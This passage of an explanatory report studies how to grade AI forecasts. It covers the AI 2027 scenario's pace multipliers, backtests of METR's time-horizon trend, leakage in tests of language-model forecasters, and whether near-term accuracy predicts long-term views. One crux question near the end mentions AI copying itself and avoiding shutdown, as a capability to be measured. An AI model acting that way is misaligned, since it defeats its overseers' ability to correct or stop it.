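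Kokotajlo replied that the speed-up had grown about as fast as expected, but from a lower starting point. When the authors wrote AI 2027, they had not seen METR's trial in which experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI. They later lowered their estimate of the early-2025 speed-up. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the scenario's start.

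Lifland described the figure as progress being "17% slower" than predicted, which would mean a multiplier of 0.83. But he also discussed why the number was so low, so the multiplier in the grading was almost certainly 0.17. He said they had compared their latest estimate with the original, unrevised starting point.

Correcting the starting point of a predicted path can change the multiplier a lot. Suppose, as an invented example, that a path has the speed-up rising from 1.3 to 1.5 in nine months, while the true figure rises from 1.1 to 1.3. Reality has only just reached the level where the path began, so the multiplier is zero, which wrongly suggests that the next stage will never come. If the rater corrects the starting point by moving the whole path down by 0.2, the multiplier is 1. Reality is nine months behind the original path but is not falling further behind.

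Kokotajlo and Lifland work for the AI Futures Project, and one of them wrote on its blog that the grading was arguably too harsh on this item. That is a fair defence of the predicted growth rate. But the critic also has a point, since the pace of research depends on how large the speed-up is, not on whether it is growing on schedule. If AI needs to reach a certain level of usefulness before the takeoff can start, a lower starting point still delays it.

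The estimates are also very uncertain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives estimates of how much AI speeds up coding, which is only one part of research. It cites a METR study that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was biased downward, and a survey of Anthropic's staff in which the average answer was 4 times. Kokotajlo's estimate was 2 times.

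### The August 2026 update

In that August 16 update, reality was moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the speed AI 2027 predicted, depending on the items and the averaging method. Kokotajlo used 75% in his own calculations. AI Futures Project had published no newer grading on its blog through October 2, 2026.

If the 65% and 75% were comparable, they would imply that progress had sped up considerably. At 65%, reality covered 5.9 months of the predicted path in the nine months to the end of 2025, and at 75% it had covered 12.4 months by mid-August 2026. The difference is 6.5 months of predicted progress in the first 7.5 months of 2026, a multiplier of 0.87.

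However, Lifland and colleagues had also changed the list of items. They dropped the computing-power predictions for late 2025 and the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor SWE-bench result. They split the research speed-up into separate estimates for public and internal AI systems, and left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data. To measure how much progress sped up, a rater would need to grade the same items on both dates.

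The worst miss in August was on how much the public cares about AI. The survey the authors had chosen to measure this showed no progress, although they thought AI had become much more prominent. In the comments on the update, one reader said he trusted the survey more than their impressions, because the authors mostly meet people interested in AI. One author accepted that people with no further evidence should trust the survey more.

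He also relayed a better objection, which is that AI's rate of improvement doesn't depend on whether the public notices. The prediction about public attention therefore belongs in a grade of the whole scenario but not in an estimate of when AI will automate coding. He said Lifland and colleagues perhaps should have left it out, which would have made their estimated dates earlier. The reader agreed that he would grade it separately.

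### From a multiplier to new dates

To turn a multiplier into a date, the authors divide the waiting time in the scenario by m and add the result to the starting date. With April 2025 written as 2025.25 and full coding automation at the start of 2027, a pace of 75% gives

2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25)/0.75 = 2027.58,

or about August 2027. The same formula reproduces the dates in the February grading, where 65% put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. The table applies it to the other averages as well.

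| Pace multiplier | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 (lowest category average) | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 0.65 (February's overall figure) | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.75 (Kokotajlo's figure in August) | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.84 (median of single predictions) | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 0.90 (top of August's range) | March 2027 | April 2028 |

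The first and fourth rows come from the same February data, but their dates for coding automation are 11 months apart. Small errors in the multiplier have large effects because so much of the path remains. After nine months, multipliers of 0.65 and 0.75 differ by less than one month of progress along the path, but their predicted dates for coding automation differ by more than four months.

The formula also assumes that the delay will keep growing in proportion to the time elapsed. At 65% of the predicted speed, reality was about three months behind at the end of 2025. If it had followed the path at full speed from then on, coding automation would have come around April 2027. The formula gives December 2027, so about eight of the eleven months of delay are extrapolated. Proportional delay is plausible if the forecast used the wrong growth rate, but a fixed delay makes more sense if its only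 error was about where AI stood in April 2025.

Another assumption is that every part of the path slows equally. Suppose full coding automation needs two things, both predicted for the start of 2027, and one is progressing at full pace and the other at half pace. The average multiplier is 0.75, which puts full coding automation in August 2027. But the slower one won't arrive until October 2028, and full coding automation can't happen before then. The average is more reasonable if a fast-moving item can substitute for a slow one.

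Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and in the number of researchers to slow. They used their newer model to adjust the simple formula's result for this, which moved the predicted takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their personal forecasts were separate from this result. In February, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

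In August, Kokotajlo moved his forecast just one month earlier because of the 75% figure. He found it interesting that the result was close to the dates from three other methods, which extrapolate time horizons, the coding speed-up and revenue. The agreement is less impressive than it seems, because the grading of AI 2027 also uses time horizons, revenue and a closely related speed-up. If revenue grows unusually fast for a reason unrelated to AI's abilities, both the grading and the revenue extrapolation will give earlier dates.

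### A scenario is not a distribution

A scenario describes a single path and, unlike a date forecast, doesn't spread probability over many possible dates. AI 2027 gives no probability that coding automation will come by the end of 2028, so a rater can't calculate a Brier score or a CRPS for it. She also can't tell from the story alone whether a multiplier of 0.65 should have surprised its writers.

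In *50*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland explained how the authors chose the dates. The timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but his median had moved later by the time they published. Moving the takeoff to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, and all of them still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or nearly so.

The most likely year for a milestone can be far from the median year. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, which is somewhat more capable than an AI that automates coding, was 2030, while the scenario had it in March 2027. If we read his median as a constant pace from April 2025, he expected a multiplier of about 0.4, so 0.65 was faster than he expected. Yet he and Kokotajlo report that their expected dates moved later over 2025. Both can be true if he expected 2025 to go roughly as in the scenario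 and most of the delay to come afterward.

The story also couldn't just consist of the most likely event at every step. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picked the likelier outcome would never include it, even though the chance of it happening at least once in two years is 52%. The authors therefore included some details they thought unlikely. For instance, they had to give the AI specific goals, and Lifland recalled assigning the ones they chose a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

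A rater should count a miss on one of these details less heavily than a miss on a forecast the authors were confident about. If the authors had published a distribution for the multiplier along with the scenario, she could have scored their forecast of the pace.

### The stage nobody has observed

The gradings cover the part of the story where AI improves without transforming research. One reader of Second Thoughts objected that AI 2027 is two stories, with fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and then a huge jump. Accurate predictions in the first story do not show that the second is right.

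The predicted path has the 80% time horizon reaching 120 hours by the end of December. METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos in May, so it would have to double about every 45 days, about twice as fast as METR's quickest recent trend. The predicted path was much less steep in 2025, so being on pace that year is weak evidence that AI can keep up with the later part.

The speed-up also matters more later in the path. Work that would take people two years takes 12 months with a speed-up of 2 and 20 months with a speed-up of 1.2. An error in the estimated speed-up changed the dates little in 2025, when the authors think AI was speeding up research only slightly, but the same kind of error could change them by years during the takeoff.

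Another objection is that the scenario's causal links may be wrong. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* calls it a heavy assumption that a high SWE-bench score will lead to practical improvements and then to much faster research. A pace multiplier cannot test this assumption because it measures each quantity separately. Scores and revenue could both reach their predicted levels on time without one causing the other.

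The blogger behind Second Thoughts wrote that people who expect an explosive takeoff and people who expect something more complicated make the same predictions until AI is extremely capable. Lifland replied that, taken literally, this would mean no evidence could distinguish the two views before then. He expected plenty of evidence, though it would need careful interpretation. The blogger agreed he had overstated the point and changed his text to say the predictions do not diverge "much".

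If someone who expects a takeoff gave a 30% chance to a pace near 65% in 2025, and a sceptic gave it 25%, that result favours the first person's view by only 1.2 to 1. Evidence about research would be more useful. In the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one author said that a solid trend in how much AI speeds up coding would be significantly better than the time-horizon trend. But Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that anyone could be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

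### Authors who grade themselves

AI 2027 was graded by its own forecasters, who chose the items, estimated the uncertain ones and decided how to average them. In some ways they were hard on themselves. They used the average that gave 65% instead of the one that gave 84%, and they kept the unrevised starting point for the research speed-up.

Their qualitative grades left more room for judgment. The scenario had OpenBrain 3 to 9 months ahead of its competitors, while Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real lead among the top American companies at 0 to 2 months. They also wrote that AI's ability to help make biological weapons seemed on track, because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their official risk levels. A reader pointed out that Anthropic had only said it could not rule out the need for the higher level. Another noticed that new models were reaching the public much sooner after development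 than the scenario suggested. One of the authors agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it.

By August, the authors thought the section on early 2026 had been very accurate but considered the one on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. China did not appear to have merged its AI projects as the scenario described. The authors judged the claim that Chinese models would be about six months behind to be "basically right". In support, one version of the update gives a measured gap of four months, and another gives seven. Either may be close enough, but the scenario never specified how large an error would still count as right.

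## Testing forecasting models on past data

Anyone grading a scenario has to wait for the world to reach its dates. If a forecast comes from a repeatable method, such as fitting a curve to past results, a rater can also test the method on years that are already over. Such a test is a *backtest*, and it has five steps:

1. Choose a past date, such as the start of 2024.
2. Remove everything that nobody could have known by then.
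3. Fit the method to what remains.
4. Use it to forecast the period after that date.
5. Score the forecasts against what happened.

The rater usually repeats the test with several dates, since a method can do well in one period by luck. She gets a result immediately, but it is only as reliable as the second step.

### METR's trend and the models that followed

The best-known extrapolation of AI capability is METR's time-horizon trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) measured the 50% time horizons of 12 leading models released from 2019 to 2025 and fitted a straight line to their logarithms. The horizon doubled every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). Extending the line gave a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in about mid-2029.

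*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which proposes a competing hypothesis, notes that METR reports an R² of 0.98 for its exponential trend line and treats this as strong evidence of exponential growth. But R² measures how close a line comes to the points used to fit it, so a high value doesn't show that the line can predict later results.

Kwa and colleagues also ran something like a backtest in reverse. After starting with models from 2023 and 2024, they created 66 very short tasks so that they could also measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Models from 2023 onward, without the short tasks, gave a doubling time of 172 days. Extrapolating back four years at that rate from GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes gives 0.9 seconds for GPT-2. The measured figure was 2 seconds, a small error given that the horizon grew more than a hundredfold over that period. In an earlier version of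 the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the recent and long-run growth rates agreed to within 11%. In the current version, which includes OpenAI's o3, the recent rate is about 20% higher.

Later models are a harder test of the trend because nobody had seen them when METR published it. The table extends the trend from two starting points, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. It also shows the 143-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for models from 2024. All horizons are in minutes.

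| Later model | 207 days, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 207 days, from o3 | 143 days, from o3 | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (old task suite) | 97 | 137 | 163 | 138 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (old suite) | 140 | 198 | 276 | 289 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (new suite) | 191 | 325 | 506 | 719 |

The long-run trend predicted GPT-5 almost perfectly when extended from o3, but o3 was already well above the trend line. For Opus 4.6, released a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the forecast was too low by a factor of 2.2 or 3.8, depending on the starting point. The 143-day trend was more accurate but also too low. Kwa and colleagues had mentioned that growth might be faster but had little confidence in this, because only seven leading models dated from 2024 and 2025.

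One of the trend's main authors, writing for METR (2026), said that horizons had risen about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, compared with the 2.5 times implied by the 207-day trend. He still thought the paper had done well on its most important numbers, the long-run slope and the date for one-month tasks. The slope did hold up in METR's January 2026 revision. But adding a few new models barely changes a slope fitted to seven years of data, so forecasts can become increasingly too low while the slope stays stable.

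The mid-2029 forecast can't be fully judged yet, but it now looks late. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours is 3.8 doublings short of 167 hours. Even at the old rate of 207 days per doubling, the horizon would reach 167 hours in about April 2028, slightly before the start of the paper's 80% interval.

### A backtest of benchmark forecasts

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used backtests to choose between six ways of predicting a model's benchmark scores. Each method starts from either the model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Two methods predict the score directly from that input, using an S-shaped curve. The other four first predict a general measure of ability, then convert it into a score. That measure is either Elo, a rating based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, or PC-1, the single number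 that best summarises a model's results on many benchmarks.

They took 38 models with scores on six benchmarks and split them by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and forecast the second, then fitted it to the first two and forecast the third, and so on. They calculated PC-1 using only the data available at each step. The table gives the typical error (root mean square error) for leading models, where 0.1 is ten percentage points.

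| Route to the benchmark score | From computing power | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The method that went from release date through PC-1 did best on past data. Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best method, which replaces PC-1 with Elo, for their real forecasts because most leading models had an Elo rating but not all the benchmark scores that PC-1 needs. They predicted that by January 2026 the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and that agents with little tuning would score 0.73 on RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches human experts.

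Epoch AI reported results of 80.9% and 1.13 for the end of 2025. The first error, about six points, is within what the backtest would suggest. The second error is far larger, and AI passed the expert level about a year before the predicted date of December 2026. Part of the gap may come from tuning, since the forecast assumed little of it. The 95% interval for reaching the expert level included 2025, but it ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so almost any result would have fallen inside it.

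The backtest could not have given much warning. Some of its test periods lasted only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence about accuracy over longer ones. Its six benchmarks tested knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, while the forecasts were about agents that write software or do research. Nearly all the models predated those that reason at length before answering, which Pimpale and colleagues give as a reason progress might be faster than they forecast.

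### Two curves with the same past

A method can pass every available backtest and still be useless for distant dates, because very different curves can look alike over a short period. Suppose the time horizon grew from 22.5 minutes to 12 hours over the 20 months before January 2026, which is five doublings. An exponential curve that doubles every four months fits this growth. So can a *superexponential* curve, which grows faster than an exponential. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the five doublings take 4.9, 4.4, 4.0, 3.6 and 3.2 months, which also add up to about 20 months.

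The two curves are never more than about 26% apart during those 20 months. METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, although comparisons between models are somewhat more precise. The curves would also be hard to tell apart in a backtest. If a rater fitted both curves to the first 12 months of exponential growth and forecast the next eight months, the superexponential forecast would be too high by a factor of only 1.6.

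After January 2026 they separate quickly.

| Horizon reached | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | April 2027 | October 2026 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | June 2028 | April 2027 |
| 100 working years | September 2030 | November 2027 |
| Infinite | Never | May 2028 |

The exponential takes 4n months to double n more times. The superexponential takes 28.8 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which is always less than 28.8. It therefore reaches an infinite horizon a few weeks before the exponential reaches a horizon of one working year.

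Kwa and colleagues considered more flexible curves but decided that 12 models were too few to fit them without overfitting. A curve that eventually levels off is also hard to rule out. METR explains that the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of its ceiling. Errors in a model's measured horizon affect forecasts much less than errors in the doubling time. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, halving the measured horizon delays the forecast date for one-month tasks by 0.6 years, while making the doubling time twice as long delays it by 4.8 years.

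### The dispute over the model behind AI 2027

The same difficulty led to a public dispute over the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. In one version of that model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last. In June 2025 the blogger titotal argued in a long critique that the evidence did not support this curve and that the resulting dates hardly depended on how capable AI was at the start.

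The formula above shows how that can happen, because the time left before an infinite horizon is ten times the length of the next doubling, whatever the current horizon is. If the next doubling takes 2.9 months, an AI with a 12-hour horizon and one with a 12-second horizon would both reach an infinite horizon in about 29 months. A forecaster could therefore get the current horizon wrong by a factor of thousands and barely change the predicted date.

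The model's authors accepted some of the criticism but defended the idea that growth will eventually be faster than exponential. One reasonable argument for this is that an AI that could do every task a human expert can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. But this doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or how strong it is.

The revised model published in December 2025 remains sensitive to the same assumption. According to METR, changing one parameter, which controls how much easier or harder successive doublings become, can move the forecast date of the first AI that automates coding anywhere from 2028 to 2050. METR adds that there is little data for setting its value.

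New results can rule out a particular curve without showing whether its general shape is right. In August 2025 a forum commenter, tdko, called GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against the superexponential model, because the curve in AI 2027's published graph reached four hours by the end of that year. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its page in December, had an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The published curve was therefore much too high, but the time horizon had kept pace with the forecasting model's central trajectory, which also accelerates.

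### Knowing how things turned out

A backtest overstates a method's accuracy when information from the hidden period influences the method, and one obvious source of that information is the designer's own knowledge. Anyone who fits a curve to METR's data today knows that growth sped up around 2024. She may start her fit in that year, or choose the 143-day trend over the 207-day one, and then find that her method would have forecast 2025 rather well. Testing many versions can also make a method look better than it is. If 20 worthless methods each have an independent 10% chance of passing a backtest by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 88%.

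The data can also reflect hindsight. Nobody could have fitted METR's trend in 2020, because neither the measure nor the tasks existed. METR mostly makes tasks that current models cannot do but might manage in a year or two, and it wrote its shortest tasks to measure models that were already old. A backtest that starts in 2020 would therefore use a measure designed by people who knew roughly what range of ability it had to cover. The surest protection is to publish the method, with all its settings, before the test period begins, but the test is then an ordinary forecast, and the rater has to wait for the outcome.

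### Questions that give away their answers

A test can also leak answers if it includes only questions that have already been settled. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a visitor from 2035 who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be "yes", because if nobody had found any by 2035, the question would still be open and the visitor could not grade the reply.

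Questions about AI leak their answers in the same way. If a test set assembled in 2026 contains only settled questions, and one asks whether AI will win a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal before 2030, the forecaster can answer "yes" without knowing anything about AI. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published forecasting set, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers like this. If 10% of questions do, a forecaster who would otherwise have a Brier score of 0.20 could score 0.18 by spotting them.

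The remedy in *Pitfalls* is essentially Lehmann's rule of dropping questions with future deadlines. It doesn't help with questions written afterwards from news reports, because news covers what happened far more than what didn't. One such set included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that set correctly.

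### Language models that have read the future

When the forecaster is a language model, its training text may describe the period it is asked to forecast. Developers publish a cutoff date for that text, but *Pitfalls* warns against relying on it. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 said it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated the meeting to November 15. It might have guessed, because the press had already discussed a possible visit in October.

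Searching the web adds more leaks. A page can keep its old date after someone updates it, and search engines use later information to rank old pages. *Pitfalls* found that a search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, returned results about US politics, although people only began to associate the date with politics in 2021.

Two test environments from 2026 are designed to close these gaps. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replays 1,568 settled events from the betting site Polymarket. At each forecast date, the model can search a fixed collection of 18.8 million news articles, limited to those dated that day or earlier. The dates come from the articles' own publication or modification data where possible, so a wrong date could still let the model see later news.

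Their choice of events also depends partly on the outcomes. Ye and colleagues removed events where the market was already almost certain of what then happened. That makes the questions harder, but it also discards some of the market's best forecasts. The market still beat all 12 models, with a Brier score of 0.498 against 0.546 for the best of them. (With several possible outcomes, these scores add up the squared errors for each, so they can exceed 1.)

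*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tests agents on 287 questions posed as of July 1, 2026. The agents can search about 20 million news pages captured before that date, which cannot contain later news. They can also search the live web, but a language model first checks each page and withholds any whose timing is unclear. The model is not given the question or the answer, so it cannot favour pages that point to the right outcome.

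This checker withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages. When Wang and colleagues had it review 3,087 pages again with more effort, it found later information in 14 (0.5%) that it had originally passed. If an agent sees 20 pages for a question and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is nearly 10%, though most leaks would probably be unrelated to the question. The true leak rate may be higher, since the same checker could miss a leak both times. But access to the archive alone improved the forecasts of all eight models tested with search, so leaks from the web cannot explain the whole benefit of research.

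No environment can remove what a model learned in training, so Wang and colleagues chose a date after the training cutoffs of all the models they tested. They checked for leakage by having the models forecast without search. The best model scored 55.0 on an index where a constant forecast of 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. They concluded that no model appeared to have learned the outcomes. This check would catch widespread leakage but not a small amount, because a model that had memorized 5% of the answers and forecast 50% on every other question would score only 51.3.

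Both environments test forecasts made weeks or months ahead. To backtest a language model on ten-year forecasts, a rater would need a model whose training text ended in 2016, and no language model from that time could have done the task.

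## What near-term accuracy says about long-term forecasts

Many long-range forecasts of AI come from human judgment, which a rater can't rerun on old data as she can a curve-fitting method. Often the only evidence about that judgment is how the same people did on questions that have already been resolved. She has to decide how much that record should change her trust in their forecasts for 2040 or 2100.

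A track record is clearly useful over short periods. Sarma and colleagues point to a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. It showed that tracking accuracy can identify people and methods that substantially beat simple baselines. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* reports that psychological traits helped predict who would do well in forecasting competitions when there were few results, but past accuracy became the better predictor as results accumulated. However, the record and the later forecasts came from the same competitions. Someone rating AI forecasts wants to use accuracy about exam scores in 2024 to judge forecasts of when general AI will arrive, which may be decades away.

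### The 2022 tournament, three years later

One aim of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was to learn whether people with particular long-term views make more accurate short-term forecasts. Participants made their forecasts between June and October 2022, and 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on those 38.

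The settled questions covered subjects as different as bioweapons, carbon capture and AI benchmarks. A rater cannot average people's errors across them directly, because the errors are in different units, such as dollars for the price of hydrogen and percentage points for a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore reports accuracy in standard deviations from the median participant. To calculate the simplest such measure, the rater takes the median participant's error on a question, subtracts the forecaster's error and divides by the standard deviation of everyone's errors.

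Suppose a forecaster is off by $2 per kilogram in forecasting the price of hydrogen, when the median error is $3 and the standard deviation is $1. She scores +1. On an AI question, her Brier score is 0.92, when the median is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.06, so she scores +0.5. Her average score is +0.75.

A score like this only compares forecasters with each other. If everyone gave an event a 2% chance and it happened, the median participant would still score zero. Questions on which people nearly agree can also count for too much, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns a trivial difference into a large score.

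The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

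The institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The overall scores are therefore a poor guide to the long-term dispute. Someone who always assumes that the world changes slowly would score well on most of these questions, but much of the dispute is about whether that assumption holds for AI.

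Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the Mathematical Olympiad. The benchmarks are MATH (mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts).

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
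| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | – |

The experts did better on all four, but they did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their lead on AI might reflect insight or specialists' usual optimism about their own field, which happened to be justified this time.

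### What the Olympiad result is worth

The experts gave Olympiad gold a probability of 8.6% and the other group gave it 2.3%, so on this question alone the result favours the experts by 8.6/2.3, or 3.7 to 1. A rater who began with no preference, and who assumes that one group's probabilities were right, should now give a 79% chance that the experts' were. But both groups gave a low probability to something that happened, and a forecaster who had said 50% would be ahead of the experts by 5.8 to 1.

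The result itself looks solid, though there are disputes over which wordings of the question it satisfied. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems scored 42 out of 42 at the next contest, in July 2026.

Better language models raise the scores on several tests at once, so the four outcomes in the table are not independent. If they were independent for both groups, we could multiply the four ratios to get about 65 to 1. Suppose instead that any course of events that produced the Olympiad gold would also have produced the three benchmark scores. The chance of all four outcomes is then the chance of the gold, and the combined ratio is 3.7 to 1, the same as for the gold alone.

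Multiplying the separate probabilities could even put the wrong group ahead. If the superforecasters thought the outcomes went together like this, they gave all four a 2.3% chance. If the experts thought the outcomes were independent, they gave all four only a 0.2% chance, and the results would favour the superforecasters by more than 11 to 1. It is unlikely that the two groups differed in this way, but nobody can rule it out from the separate probabilities alone. To measure the joint evidence correctly, organisers have to ask for the probability that all the outcomes happen, or for the probability of each given the others.

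Early settlement also affects this comparison. Without a win in July 2025, the comparison would have favoured the superforecasters by 97.7 to 91.4, or 1.07 to 1. But the question would have stayed open because it asked for a year, so a record of settled questions would have omitted the superforecasters' advantage.

### From a medal to a date for general AI

The 3.7 to 1 ratio is about Olympiad gold. It should affect a rater's trust in the two groups' dates for general AI only if the rater has some reason to think that the group with the better view of one question also has the better view of the other. In a simple model of this link, exactly one group is right about each question, and r is the chance that the same group is right about both. After the medal, the experts have a 79% chance of being right about the Olympiad, so their chance of being right about general AI is 0.79r + 0.21(1 −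 r).

| Chance that the same group is right about both (r) | Chance that the experts are right about general AI | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 60% | 56% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 75% | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 90% | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 100% | 79% | 3.7 to 1 |

If r is 50%, near-term and long-term accuracy are unrelated, and the medal has no bearing on general AI. If r is 60%, a modest link, most of the medal's evidence about near-term accuracy does not carry over to the long-term question. Even a hundred more results like the Olympiad could not raise the experts' chance of being right about general AI above 60%, because they would only make her surer about which group was right on the near-term questions. Once that is reasonably clear, evidence about r is more useful than another benchmark result.

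The tournament offers only indirect evidence about r. The institute compared participants' near-term accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. No outcomes were available for those risks, so the organisers had to judge the estimates by reciprocal scoring. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concludes that short-term accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-term estimates are most credible.

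These correlations don't show whether near-term skill carries over to long-term forecasts, because they compare accuracy with opinions about 2100, and nobody knows how accurate those opinions are. If good and bad forecasters hold the same mix of views, giving the good ones more weight barely changes the overall estimate, whether or not their skill carries over. A score based on 38 questions also measures skill imprecisely, which pushes any correlation toward zero. If luck caused 60% of the variance in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.19. Finally, the scores combined questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so the correlations might have been different for AI questions alone.

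### People who expect general AI soon

The 2025 survey that Epoch AI reviewed allows a more direct comparison, because respondents gave both benchmark forecasts and a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The 421 respondents came mainly through the organisers' X posts and newsletter. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, which is unusually early.

Forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. Their accuracy scores on the benchmark questions averaged −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the later group. Higher is better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. A difference that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

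The year's results gave neither group much of an advantage because the median forecasts were close to the actual scores on several tests. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Progress was faster than expected on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, where the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. It was slower than expected on SWE-bench Verified.

Accuracy also depended on when people answered. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards.

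The largest misses were outside the benchmarks. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the ranges that respondents thought were 80% likely to contain the revenue figure did so, compared with 70% to 87% on the five benchmarks. Part of the revenue miss came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The true figure for the end of 2024 was probably about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

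Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the survey, but it is hard to draw a lesson about timelines from her record. She writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark but underestimated revenue, expecting only about $17 billion. Her errors are a reason to move her dates for general AI later if benchmark scores are the better guide, but earlier if revenue is, and her record doesn't show which guide is better.

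### Asking people what would change their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the tournament's specialists were more pessimistic than its superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI, and that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 22 people in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were domain experts concerned about AI. They disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median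 estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, the institute expects the answer to narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, a reduction of about 5%.

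Arithmetic partly explains the small number. Suppose both sides give a question the same chance of a "yes". Each side's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates it would hold after a "yes" and after a "no", weighted by that chance, or it would already have changed its mind. The average gap after the answer therefore can't be smaller than the gap today. A near-term question can be expected to narrow the gap only if the two sides disagree about the chance of a "yes".

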